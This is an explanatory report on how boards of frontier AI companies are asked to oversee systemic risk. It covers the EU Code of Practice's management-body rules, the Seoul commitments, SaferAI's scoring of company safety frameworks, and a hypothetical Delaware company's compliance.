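# What boards of frontier AI companies are asked to do about systemic risk

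## What is a board, and what does overseeing systemic risk mean?

A board of directors is the group of people with final authority over a company. Directors choose the chief executive, approve the largest decisions and monitor the people who run the business day to day. The risks they watch for depend on the industry, such as bad loans at a bank or poor maintenance at an airline. Over the past few years, governments and researchers have asked the boards of companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to watch for the newer risk that one of those models contributes to harm on a very large scale.

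The most detailed official request comes from the EU. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety and security chapter, one of three, covers the risks of the most advanced models and who inside a company answers for them. This report calls that chapter "the Code" and the companies that have signed it "Signatories". They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as xAI, which signed only the safety chapter (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Meta refused to sign, as CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported at the time.

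### Directors and executives

Many American companies incorporate in Delaware. The state's *General Corporation Law* makes a board responsible for a company's affairs, which it can manage itself or direct others to manage. At nearly every large company, the board leaves the daily work to officers (a chief executive, a finance chief, perhaps a head of research) and holds them to account. Shareholders elect the board's directors, and the holders of a majority of the shares can usually vote a director out. The board can also delegate work to a committee of one or more directors, with most of the full board's powers. A board risk committee is a standing committee that oversees risk management.

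A person can be both a director and an executive, as chief executives usually are. A director who has no management job is a non-executive director and normally serves part-time. Lawyers call a single board with both executive and non-executive directors a one-tier board.

Large German companies typically split management and supervision between two boards. Daimler Truck says that its Board of Management runs the company, its Supervisory Board appoints, supervises and dismisses the managers, and nobody may belong to both. The Supervisory Board can't take over running the business, but it can require its consent for certain kinds of transaction. This two-tier structure isn't universal even in Germany, since a company that takes the European legal form known as an SE can have a single administrative board, according to the legal directory Legal 500. The OECD (2025) compared 52 jurisdictions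 and found that 24 have one-tier boards, 7 have two-tier boards, 18 let companies choose between them, and 3 offer several options including a hybrid.

In a two-tier company, the people who supervise are always separate from those who manage. In a Delaware company, the chief executive may be in the room, with a vote, while the board discusses how well the chief executive has handled a risk. But directors on a single board take part in strategy from the start, so they may hear about a new model earlier than members of a German supervisory board would.

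The Code had to cover both systems, so it uses a wider term, "management body". The glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines this as a corporate organ with two functions under national law. The executive function is to set the company's strategy, objectives and direction and to manage it day to day. The supervisory function is to oversee and monitor executives' decisions. Depending on the country, different members of the body or separate parts of it perform the two functions.

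This fits a German company exactly, but an American one slightly less well. The drafters' examples of people in the executive function include a head of research and a chief risk officer, neither of whom would ordinarily be a director in a Delaware company. The sensible reading is that the executive function includes senior officers whether or not they sit on the board, and that the supervisory function falls mainly to the non-executive directors.

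### What counts as systemic risk

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently from finance, where it means the danger that one bank's failure brings down others. The Act's definition is at point 65 of *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, and it has three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, for instance through the products that other firms build on a model. The Act defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be.

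A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software and writes the code to exploit them could let a small criminal gang attack hospitals and power companies in several countries at once. Such an attack used to take a team of specialists. Another model could coach someone with little laboratory training through the steps of making a dangerous pathogen. Signatories must always assess both kinds of danger, along with loss of control (people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model) and the harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A chatbot that misquotes an airline's refund policy may lose a passenger money and get the airline sued, but this is not a systemic risk, because a much older model could make the same mistake.

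When directors discuss "risk", they mostly mean risk to the company, so those who already spend hours on it may assume that they already oversee systemic risk. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) reports that risk teams at the large technology companies it examined dealt mainly with risks such as litigation and reputational damage, and that harm to society was not usually a major concern.

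Signatories commit to writing a Safety and Security Framework (a "safety framework") that explains how they will handle systemic risk across all their relevant models. For each of the main risks, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do and describes the protections needed at each tier. For network attacks, a low tier might be a model that helps a novice understand a known flaw, and a high tier might be a model that carries out a whole attack on a well-defended network by itself. The company also has to explain when it will consider a risk acceptable and who is responsible for what.

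In a Model Report, a Signatory argues that a particular model, or sometimes a few closely related ones, satisfies the company's safety framework. The Signatory prepares the report before putting the model on the market and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company justifies in detail its view that the systemic risks are acceptable, gives the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describes how it decided to go ahead.

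Companies set their own level of acceptable risk. CSET sees some protection in fixing the risk tiers before a launch, because the company then can't loosen them to suit that launch. This protection is limited, because a Signatory can revise its safety framework between launches if it records what changed and why. Much therefore depends on who has to approve the revision.

### Four jobs around one risk

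Measure 8.1 of the Code separates four jobs that are often lumped together as "managing" AI risk: owning a risk, supporting and monitoring its management, giving assurance, and overseeing the whole. Suppose a company is about to release a model that writes excellent software. During testing, staff find that it can also spot weaknesses in other people's networks and write working code to break in.

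The head of research owns this risk. A risk owner is the executive whose part of the business creates the risk and who therefore has to manage it. Here that means deciding how to reduce the risk, such as by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, or perhaps giving access at first only to vetted security firms. The owner is also responsible for the response if attackers misuse the model anyway.

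A chief risk officer, or someone with a similar title, supports and monitors that work. The risk officer's staff carry out risk assessments and use methods that researchers may lack, such as estimating how much the model adds to what a criminal group could already do. They also challenge the researchers. For example, if the researchers tested the model without the tools a real attacker would give it, its score will be too low, and the risk officer should say so. In the arrangement that the Code treats as sufficient, the risk officer cannot also run research or product development, because they would then be monitoring their own work.

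Assurance concerns the process more than the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) defines it as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. It usually comes from internal audit, a team inside the company that reports to the board rather than to the managers it examines. An internal auditor in the example would check whether the researchers ran every test that the safety framework calls for, whether anyone left out an unfavourable result, and whether the filters work as the head of research described. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains that the risk officer reports the level of risk to the board, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that report.

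An outside laboratory that tests the model's hacking skill gives the board narrower assurance, because it checks only one technical claim. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found several such tests at frontier developers, but little evidence of assurance that covered the governance of the whole company.

The directors are responsible for oversight. They read reports from the head of research, the risk officer and the auditor, ask why the accounts differ, and make sure that each of the three has enough people, money and computing power. They leave running the tests and choosing or redesigning the filters to others. If the auditor reports that nobody tried the model with an attacker's tools, the directors have to make sure that somebody does, and find out why nobody had. A board that receives only one slide a year on cyber risk isn't doing this job.

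The division follows the three lines model, a scheme for assigning risk work that became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Schuett describes the version issued in 2020 by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. Managers who make and sell the product form the first line, specialists who help and challenge them form the second, and internal audit is the third. Management and internal audit both report to the governing body, usually the board. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors across 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model reported that their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of the model's effect on risk, only some evidence for internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinationals in Germany. Critics add that second-line staff come to share the outlook of the profit-seekers they monitor, and that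 when several people share responsibility, no one really takes it. The model is a reasonable way to settle who does what, but it gives a board little reason to be confident that the risk has fallen.

### Why executives need a check

The release of the network-breaking model might bring in large contracts, and a rival may be about to launch something similar. The executives who would gain pay, shares or standing from the release also judge whether the test results are bad enough to stop it. Schuett argues that researchers under pressure to ship may play down a worrying result without being aware of it. He adds that a pause costs a company so much that staff have a strong reason to find the existing safeguards adequate. Competition adds to the pressure. Gomez and colleagues, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, put major model releases at roughly one every 110 days. These arguments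 are based on incentives rather than records of particular decisions, but critics of risk management in banking have described the same pull towards profit.

The harm from systemic risk can fall mostly on people outside the company. A lender that makes reckless loans loses its own money, but if criminals use a company's AI model to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, and they had no say in the model's release. An executive who adds up costs and benefits for the company will count all of the revenue but only the harm that comes back to it as lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation.

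Directors can help counter the executives' conflict of interest. Non-executives have no launch to deliver, and a board can replace a chief executive who keeps putting profit before safety. But directors lack knowledge, because they learn about the company largely from the executives whose judgement they have to test. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, and Delaware law even protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman; the directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. Altman returned within days, and several of those directors had to resign. The affair shows how much a board's knowledge, or what it believes it knows, can matter, though Schuett cautions that many details were not public and that nobody can tell whether an internal audit team would have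 changed the outcome.

A board is a weaker remedy for harm that falls on outsiders. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that directors owe their duties of loyalty and care to the company and its stockholders. Stockholders gain from a profitable release much as executives do, so even a director with perfect information could conclude in good faith that a release is worth a small chance of disaster for other people. The Code gives directors a reason to consider outsiders too, because a Signatory must show in its Model Report why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and those are risks to the public and the wider market rather than to the company.

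## What did the Seoul commitments ask of boards, and what did companies write in reply?

More than a year before the Commission published the Code, sixteen AI companies agreed to a shorter set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, as the AI Seoul Summit opened. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American signers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI), Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, the Technology Innovation Institute and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai, now called Z.ai, from China. Others had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*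 (2024).

In the first five of the eight Seoul commitments, companies agree to assess risks, set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will stay below those thresholds, plan for a model that reaches one, and keep getting better at all of this. The hardest promise, in Commitment IV, is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing can keep its risks under the thresholds. The last two commitments are about openness to governments and the public. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

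The commitments are voluntary, and the text sets no penalty for a company that breaks them. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the announcement but said regulation would have to accompany it.

### What Commitment VI leaves open

Only Commitment VI deals with who inside a company is responsible. In it, signers agree to carry out the first five commitments, including by "developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks" and by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, reproduced in full by the document archive AGORA). The word "board" doesn't appear in the commitments.

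A company could therefore keep this promise by putting a vice-president in charge of model testing, hiring ten people to help, and reviewing the arrangement once a year. Its directors might never see a test result. The text also doesn't specify who assigns the roles or who judges whether the resources are sufficient. If the chief executive does both, the person with perhaps the most to gain from a release sets the budget of the people who might object to it. The promise doesn't require anyone to be independent of the managers they check or to report upwards. Even Commitment IV doesn't specify who decides that the safeguards have failed and the model must be withheld.

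The gap has innocent explanations. The signers come from several legal systems that give boards different jobs, and some aren't ordinary stand-alone companies. Google DeepMind, for example, belongs to Alphabet, whose board is the one that matters. Company law usually makes directors responsible for the whole business, so Commitment VI doesn't relieve them of that responsibility. But an outsider can't tell from Commitment VI whether a particular board is involved.

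Under Commitment VII, companies are expected to be open about how they carry out the first six commitments, unless disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. A paragraph about a board committee seems unlikely to do either, so a company's safety framework is a reasonable place to look for any real role its board has in overseeing severe risks.

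### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The most detailed reading of these frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Ten belong to original signers, and the other two to the chipmaker NVIDIA and the start-up Magic. Six companies had promised a framework but not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung appear in neither group.

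The researchers based 65 criteria on established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for a comprehensive treatment and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we may" scores lower than "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring on governance, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency. For each of the 780 scores, the team published its reasoning and, where it found one, a quotation, so readers can see where they disagree.

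The overall scores are low. Anthropic has the highest, at 34%, and the median is 18%. Governance scores range from 7% at Cohere to 49% at Anthropic, with a median of 20%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. For governance it is 75%, which is 55 percentage points above the median, the widest gap under any of the four headings.

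Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is a problem of adoption. Banks and airlines have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which an AI company can copy. Nobody has an equally mature method for deciding how much risk from a frontier model is tolerable, and the ceiling for risk analysis is only 39%. This seems right, though the ceiling may make the industry look better than it is. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers, and such companies may find it easier to make promises because they face less pressure to keep them.

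The governance score also depends less on boards than readers might expect. A board risk committee counts for a tenth of it, or 2.5% of a company's overall score. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scores zero on everything to do with board-level oversight and still comes second on governance.

### Where the board appears

The table shows the scores from Stelling and colleagues that bear most directly on the board, with companies in order of their governance score.

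| Company | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Reporting to senior management and board | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| G42 | 38% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Amazon | 21% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
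| Naver | 18% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Magic | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, score far higher than the other companies on board risk committees. OpenAI's framework describes a committee of directors that can review management's decisions, and Naver's gives final decisions to the board or its risk committee. Nine of the twelve companies score 10% or less, and seven of those score zero.

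Anthropic's 25% is harder to interpret. Its board approves the safety policy and receives the reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work, which is more than most of these frameworks offer. But the criterion is for a designated committee, and Anthropic didn't have one. Under this scoring, a full board that reads every report could score well below a committee that rarely meets. Anthropic also consults a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, on policy changes and gives it the same reports. The company scores 75% on the criterion for oversight outside the board, where ten companies score zero.

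The scores for reporting look better, with four companies at 50% or more. However, the criterion covers reports to senior managers as well as to directors, and the passages behind the scores are mostly about managers. OpenAI's reports go to its Safety Advisory Group, which advises the company's leadership. Amazon's go to a senior vice-president, the chief security officer and the lawyers, and G42's go to two groups of executives. Of the four, only Anthropic describes regular reporting to the directors, although OpenAI's committee can demand reports. Naver's directors may make the final decision on a risky model, but its framework, which scored 10% for reporting, says very little about what information they would have when making it.

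Internal audit is even rarer. Seven companies score zero, including the two with a strong board committee. Microsoft scores highest, at 50%, because its framework falls under company-wide procedures that include independent internal audit. The researchers couldn't tell whether the auditors examine the AI risks and controls or only check that staff followed the procedure. G42 and Anthropic get 25% for more limited reviews. So no company in the study clearly describes both a board committee for these risks and an internal audit of how it manages them.

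Companies told the public much more about how managers decide whether to go ahead with a model than about who checks those managers. Ten of the twelve score at least 50% for explaining how they make that decision.

### How far to trust the scores

The study's biggest limitation is that it scores written commitments, not practice. A zero for a board committee means only that the safety framework doesn't describe one. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, for example, are listed companies with board audit committees that may discuss dangerous models at length. A score can also overstate what a company does. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that would normally contain them. Stelling and colleagues say that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company's publications reflect how careful it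 is.

The scores also don't measure the quality of oversight. OpenAI's 90% reflects what its committee can do on paper, and would be no lower if the committee's members knew nothing about AI or approved everything put to them.

Scoring also takes judgement, and the researchers accept that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. They praise Google DeepMind for the number of councils involved in its risk decisions and name three, but elsewhere they report that version 3.0 of the company's framework replaced those names with "appropriate governance function". They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. I would put less weight on G42's second place for that reason, though its scores aren't necessarily wrong.

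Companies also have a reason to commit to less in writing than they do in practice. California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. A cautious company lawyer might well prefer a vague sentence about "governance bodies" to a precise one about when directors must meet, even if the directors already meet.

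### What has changed since

Several of the frameworks in the study are now out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists three new versions dated April 2026: Anthropic's policy (version 3.2, up from 2.2), Google DeepMind's framework (version 3.1) and Meta's second version, issued under a new name. OpenAI's framework still dated from April 2025 and xAI's from August 2025. Mistral and Z.ai, which signed in Seoul, still had none. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the percentages above aren't its latest.

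For the index, seven outside experts gave letter grades to nine companies. On safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. These grades aren't an independent check on SaferAI's results, because the institute used SaferAI's criteria and drew on its evidence. Only the grading was its own panel's work. The index also grades "governance and accountability", where Anthropic got the highest grade, a B, but three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists accountability as a feature that the policies share, but it describes the policies without scoring them.

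The panel's comments on individual companies are more useful than the grades. The institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives. Meta's new framework leaves approval to its Chief AI Officer, and a reviewer noted that it gives the board no power over deployment. xAI's framework doesn't specify who decides. OpenAI's text was unchanged. Its leadership can still reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the board's committee oversees the result. The institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the group.

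These comments suggest that little has changed since July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) applied the same board-committee criterion to five companies. One company scored 90%, one scored 25% and three scored 0%. SaferAI later found the same spread of scores among the five leading developers.

Anthropic is the exception, because version 3.2 of its policy in one case requires its directors to do more than receive reports. The chief executive still makes the final judgement on most releases, but if a comparison with competitors' models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve it. This rule covers the argument that a company in a race will find most tempting, which is that its model adds little danger because a rival's is just as bad.

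The same revisions also weakened the policy. Version 3 dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't make a model safe enough. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned such pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

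The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why. Anthropic published its reasons at length, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had loosened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification. But an explanation doesn't settle whether the new policies comply with Commitment IV, which has no exception for what competitors do.

Anthropic's change also shows that a board's power to approve the safety policy can't protect a commitment the directors no longer want to keep. Its directors already had that power under version 2.2, so they presumably agreed to drop the pause. Requiring board approval can still stop executives from loosening a policy by themselves.

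## What does the EU Code of Practice ask of the management body?

The Code requires a Signatory to decide which of its governing bodies does what about systemic risk, and to describe the arrangement to the AI Office. This makes it harder to leave directors uninformed than under the Seoul commitments, whose governance promises a company could keep without showing its directors any test results. The rules are in Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. A Signatory promises to define responsibilities for managing systemic risk at all levels of the company (Measure 8.1), to give the people who hold them suitable resources (Measure 8.2) and to promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). Outside Commitment 8, the term "management body" appears only in the glossary.

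### Who has to do what

Measure 8.1 starts with four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In the earlier example of the network-breaking model, these were the jobs of the directors, the head of research, the risk officer and the internal auditor. The Signatory must allocate them across five levels of its organisation:

1. the management body in its supervisory function, "or another suitable independent body";
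2. the management body in its executive function;
3. the relevant operational teams;
4. internal assurance providers, such as an internal audit team, if the company has any;
5. external assurance providers, such as outside auditors, if the company has any.

For directors, the phrase "or another suitable independent body" matters most. It appears in the definitions of both oversight and assurance, so a company could have a council of outsiders oversee systemic risk and receive the auditor's reports. Its non-executive directors would then do none of the four jobs, although they would keep their duties under company law. The Code allows no such substitute for the executive function.

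Signatories also allocate the work "as suitable" for their governance structure and complexity. The list treats internal auditors as optional. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of assurance, which always includes internal assurance and adds external assurance only "as appropriate". A company without an internal audit team presumably has to find someone else inside the company who can judge the risk work and did not do it.

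### The arrangement that the Code treats as sufficient

With rules this loose, a company and the AI Office could argue for months about whether responsibilities are clear. Measure 8.1 offers a way to avoid the argument. It is "presumed to be fulfilled" if the Signatory meets four conditions:

- A specific committee of the management body in its supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, is responsible for oversight. One or more suitable independent bodies can do this instead.
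- The risk owners are members of the executive function who also run the research or product work that creates the risk. They have passed narrower duties down to operational managers, such as the person in charge of one research area.
- At least one member of the executive function, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work. This person must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core business that may produce systemic risk.
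- A head of internal audit or another relevant party gives assurance to the supervisory directors or the independent body. An internal audit team or its equivalent supports that person, with outside assurance as appropriate.

The Code's provisions are lighter for smaller companies. One director can handle oversight, and the text for small companies doesn't repeat the ban on combining risk monitoring with research. The supervisory directors, rather than an internal auditor, periodically assess the company's risk work, for example by approving its assessment of its own safety framework. The Code mentions no other approval by directors, so a start-up's board might approve a document that a very large company's board never sees.

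The oversight condition requires a committee or a suitable independent body, so a full board doesn't meet it by reading every report itself. Anthropic's board worked this way under the policy that SaferAI scored, so to rely on the presumption, the company would have needed to count its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a suitable independent body. The assurance condition has a different flaw, because its examples of a "relevant party" include a sub-committee. If that means a sub-committee of the board, directors would be giving themselves assurance about the company's risk work.

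A Signatory that meets the four conditions can rely on the presumption instead of proving separately that its responsibilities are clear. The AI Office would presumably need a reason to doubt the arrangement, though the Code doesn't specify how strong that reason must be. The words "as appropriate for the systemic risks" qualify all four conditions and might provide one. For example, a risk committee that meets for an hour a year fits the literal description, but it would be hard to defend at a company whose models can break into hospital computer systems. The presumption covers only Measure 8.1, so it has no bearing on whether the company tested its model properly.

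A Signatory that misses one of the conditions can still comply by showing that it has defined clear responsibilities in some other way. One of the Code's recitals supports "alternative means" that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A Signatory that relies on alternative means must keep its justification ready for the AI Office.

A company can also choose not to follow the Code. The binding law is Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. According to the European Commission, signing the Code involves less paperwork and offers more legal certainty than those methods. But the Code's statement of objectives warns that following the Code is not conclusive evidence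 of compliance with the Act.

### Money, computing power and the tone at the top

Measure 8.2 requires signatories to ensure that "their management bodies oversee the allocation of resources" to everyone who holds a responsibility under Measure 8.1. The management body can't delegate this oversight to an independent council. The resources are people, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge, and they must be appropriate for the risks.

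Computing power belongs on the list because safety tests and products need the same chips. A thorough test of hacking skill takes many long runs, on chips that could be serving customers or training the next model. Directors can check the company's plans against standards in an appendix to the Code. Evaluation teams should have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. If the product team plans a launch ten days after the model is ready for testing, a director can spot the problem without understanding the tests.

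The Measure may also help directors. A board risk committee responsible for oversight is one of the "actors who have been assigned responsibilities", so it should have a claim to information and perhaps to its own staff. The Code doesn't specify which information.

Measure 8.2 leaves some doubt about who must do the overseeing. It refers to the management body without adding "in its supervisory function", so a company might argue that its chief executive and finance chief satisfy the measure when they set the budget. The glossary supports the opposite reading, because it makes overseeing part of the supervisory function. A safeguard that let executives check their own spending decisions would also make little sense. The better reading is that non-executive directors must be involved, but a company could dispute it.

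Under Measure 8.3, Signatories promote a healthy risk culture and take steps to ensure that the people with responsibilities have a "reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". Seven examples show what a healthy culture might look like:

- leaders set the tone from the top, for instance by explaining the safety framework to staff;
- staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk;
- incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and the people who assess risk have enough independence;
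- anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns;
- staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports;
- the company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year;
- it doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks on reasonable grounds.

These are indicators, so a company could lack one and still comply. If the chief executive's bonus depends on launch dates, staff will probably learn more from the bonus than from a good speech about caution, though the speech might seem to be enough because the text doesn't define "the top". Where the board sets the chief executive's pay, as it usually does, only the directors can change the bonus.

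### The Code in a Delaware company

Larkfield is a hypothetical Delaware company that trains a frontier model and has signed the Code. Its board consists of the chief executive and six non-executive directors. The head of research and the chief risk officer are officers of the company, but neither they nor the head of internal audit sit on the board.

The natural arrangement is for the board to set up a risk committee of three non-executives and make it responsible for oversight. The head of research owns the systemic risks and gives the manager of the coding team responsibility for the hacking risk in that team's work. The risk officer supports and monitors them all, and has no part in research or products. The head of internal audit gives assurance to the committee. When the board approves the annual budget, it checks how much money, staff and computing power each of these people will have.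 Larkfield then describes the arrangement in its safety framework.

Under a literal reading of the Code, this isn't sufficient. The risk owner and the risk officer are both supposed to be members of the management body, which in Delaware would be the board. The chief executive, the only executive on Larkfield's board, is in charge of research and products, and so could own the risk but couldn't also be the independent monitor. Larkfield would therefore have to put its risk officer on the board.

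The drafters almost certainly didn't intend this, and there is no problem if senior officers count as part of the executive function whether or not they sit on the board. The drafters explained when they adopted the term "management body" that the rules should work for companies "without distinct board and executive functions". According to a recital, the chapter should also be interpreted in light of its purpose. The same approach would help a German company whose head of research isn't on the management board. Larkfield could remove most of the doubt with a short board resolution naming the officers and the function each performs.

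It is harder to keep the risk officer independent of the chief executive. Under the Code, the risk officer can't run research, but can report to the same chief executive as the head of research. If the chief executive wants to launch, the risk officer's independence may make little difference. Although the Code doesn't require either step, Larkfield could let the risk officer report to the committee as well, and require the committee's consent before anyone dismisses the officer.

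The Code also has no explicit rule about who may sit on the committee. A committee of the management body "in its supervisory function" shouldn't include the person it supervises, so Larkfield is right to leave the chief executive off. But the chief executive still has a vote when the full board discusses resources, so the committee would do well to review the safety budget by itself first.

If Larkfield belonged to a larger group, it would also have to work out which company's board counts as the management body. The Code places its duties on the Signatory and has no rule for parents and subsidiaries. A committee of the subsidiary's directors might satisfy the wording of Measure 8.1 even if all its members were managers at the parent company.

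### Where the board comes in indirectly

Other parts of the Code can involve Larkfield's directors without mentioning them. A safety framework or Model Report is "confirmed" when it has "received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures", which Larkfield writes itself. Those procedures could require a vote of the risk committee before a framework is confirmed, or let the risk officer approve it alone.

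A Signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model covered by these rules, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. The AI Office then gets the unredacted text within five business days. A board that keeps approval of the framework for itself can't wait for a quarterly meeting that falls after the deadline. The framework must also explain how the company will determine that an update is confirmed, so the AI Office can find out whether directors have a say.

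Measure 7.2 similarly requires the Model Report to describe how the company decided to proceed with the model, including any influence from outsiders. If Larkfield's chief executive overruled the risk officer and told no director, an accurate description ought to reveal this to the AI Office. A Signatory acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late, but the interim report it sends meanwhile must include this description and everything else in Measure 7.2.

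Measure 10.1 requires Signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their systemic risk work and to show them to the AI Office on request. Board and committee minutes are an obvious place to record them, though the company needn't keep everything in one file. Signatories must keep documentation under this Measure for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, but this rule comes before the sentence on key decisions and appears to cover only technical documents. Larkfield should probably keep its minutes for that long anyway.

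The Code's glossary also hints at a role for the board. It defines insider threats as people or AI systems inside a company who might steal or sabotage a model, and its first example is "senior management". Although the Code doesn't make the connection, a company that takes this threat seriously needs somebody above its senior managers who can look into what they do, and in most companies that means the non-executive directors.

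None of these provisions requires the board to take part in the process, but they give the AI Office several chances to notice if it does not.

### What directors don't have to do

Measures 4.1 and 4.2 govern releases. Under Measure 4.1, a Signatory determines whether the risks are acceptable by applying its risk tiers or other criteria, with a safety margin for errors and uncertainty. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Neither Measure names the person or body that makes these decisions, so the chief executive could make them alone.

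The chapter doesn't require directors of a large Signatory to approve the safety framework or the risk tiers, or to read a Model Report. It also doesn't specify how often an overseeing committee should meet or what its members should know. The Code does give qualifications for the teams that test models, such as a PhD or three years of relevant experience. It sets deadlines for telling the authorities about a serious incident, but none for telling the board.

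One reason for leaving this open is that a European code that moved powers between boards and managers might clash with national company law. The Seoul text may have left it open for the same reason. The companies covered are also few and unusual, so a single template might have suited none of them well. The experts who led the drafting say in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic risk obligations.

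But the Code's vagueness is harder to excuse when it covers so few firms. The drafters could have set a few minimum duties, such as requiring directors to read the Model Report before a release, without having to account for thousands of different firms. The Code is much more precise about keeping the risk officer away from product development than about how directors should respond to the officer's reports.

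### How the drafts changed

The early drafts would have given directors more duties. In November 2024, the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), also written by independent experts, proposed that signatories give the board "or equivalent" responsibility and resources for oversight, for example by setting up a risk committee. Signatories would also assess their safety framework every year and present the result to the board. The draft invited comments on whether the rules should depend on a company's size.

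The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) replaced "board" with "management body", which the drafters took from Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. They explained that some commenters on the first draft wanted wording that suited different structures. Others had asked for stronger oversight, so the drafters added possible performance indicators. Under one of these, supervisors would receive at least all the information the company documented for the authorities to request. Under another, larger companies would have an internal audit team that "reports directly" to the supervisors. The supervisors would also receive assessments of the safety framework.

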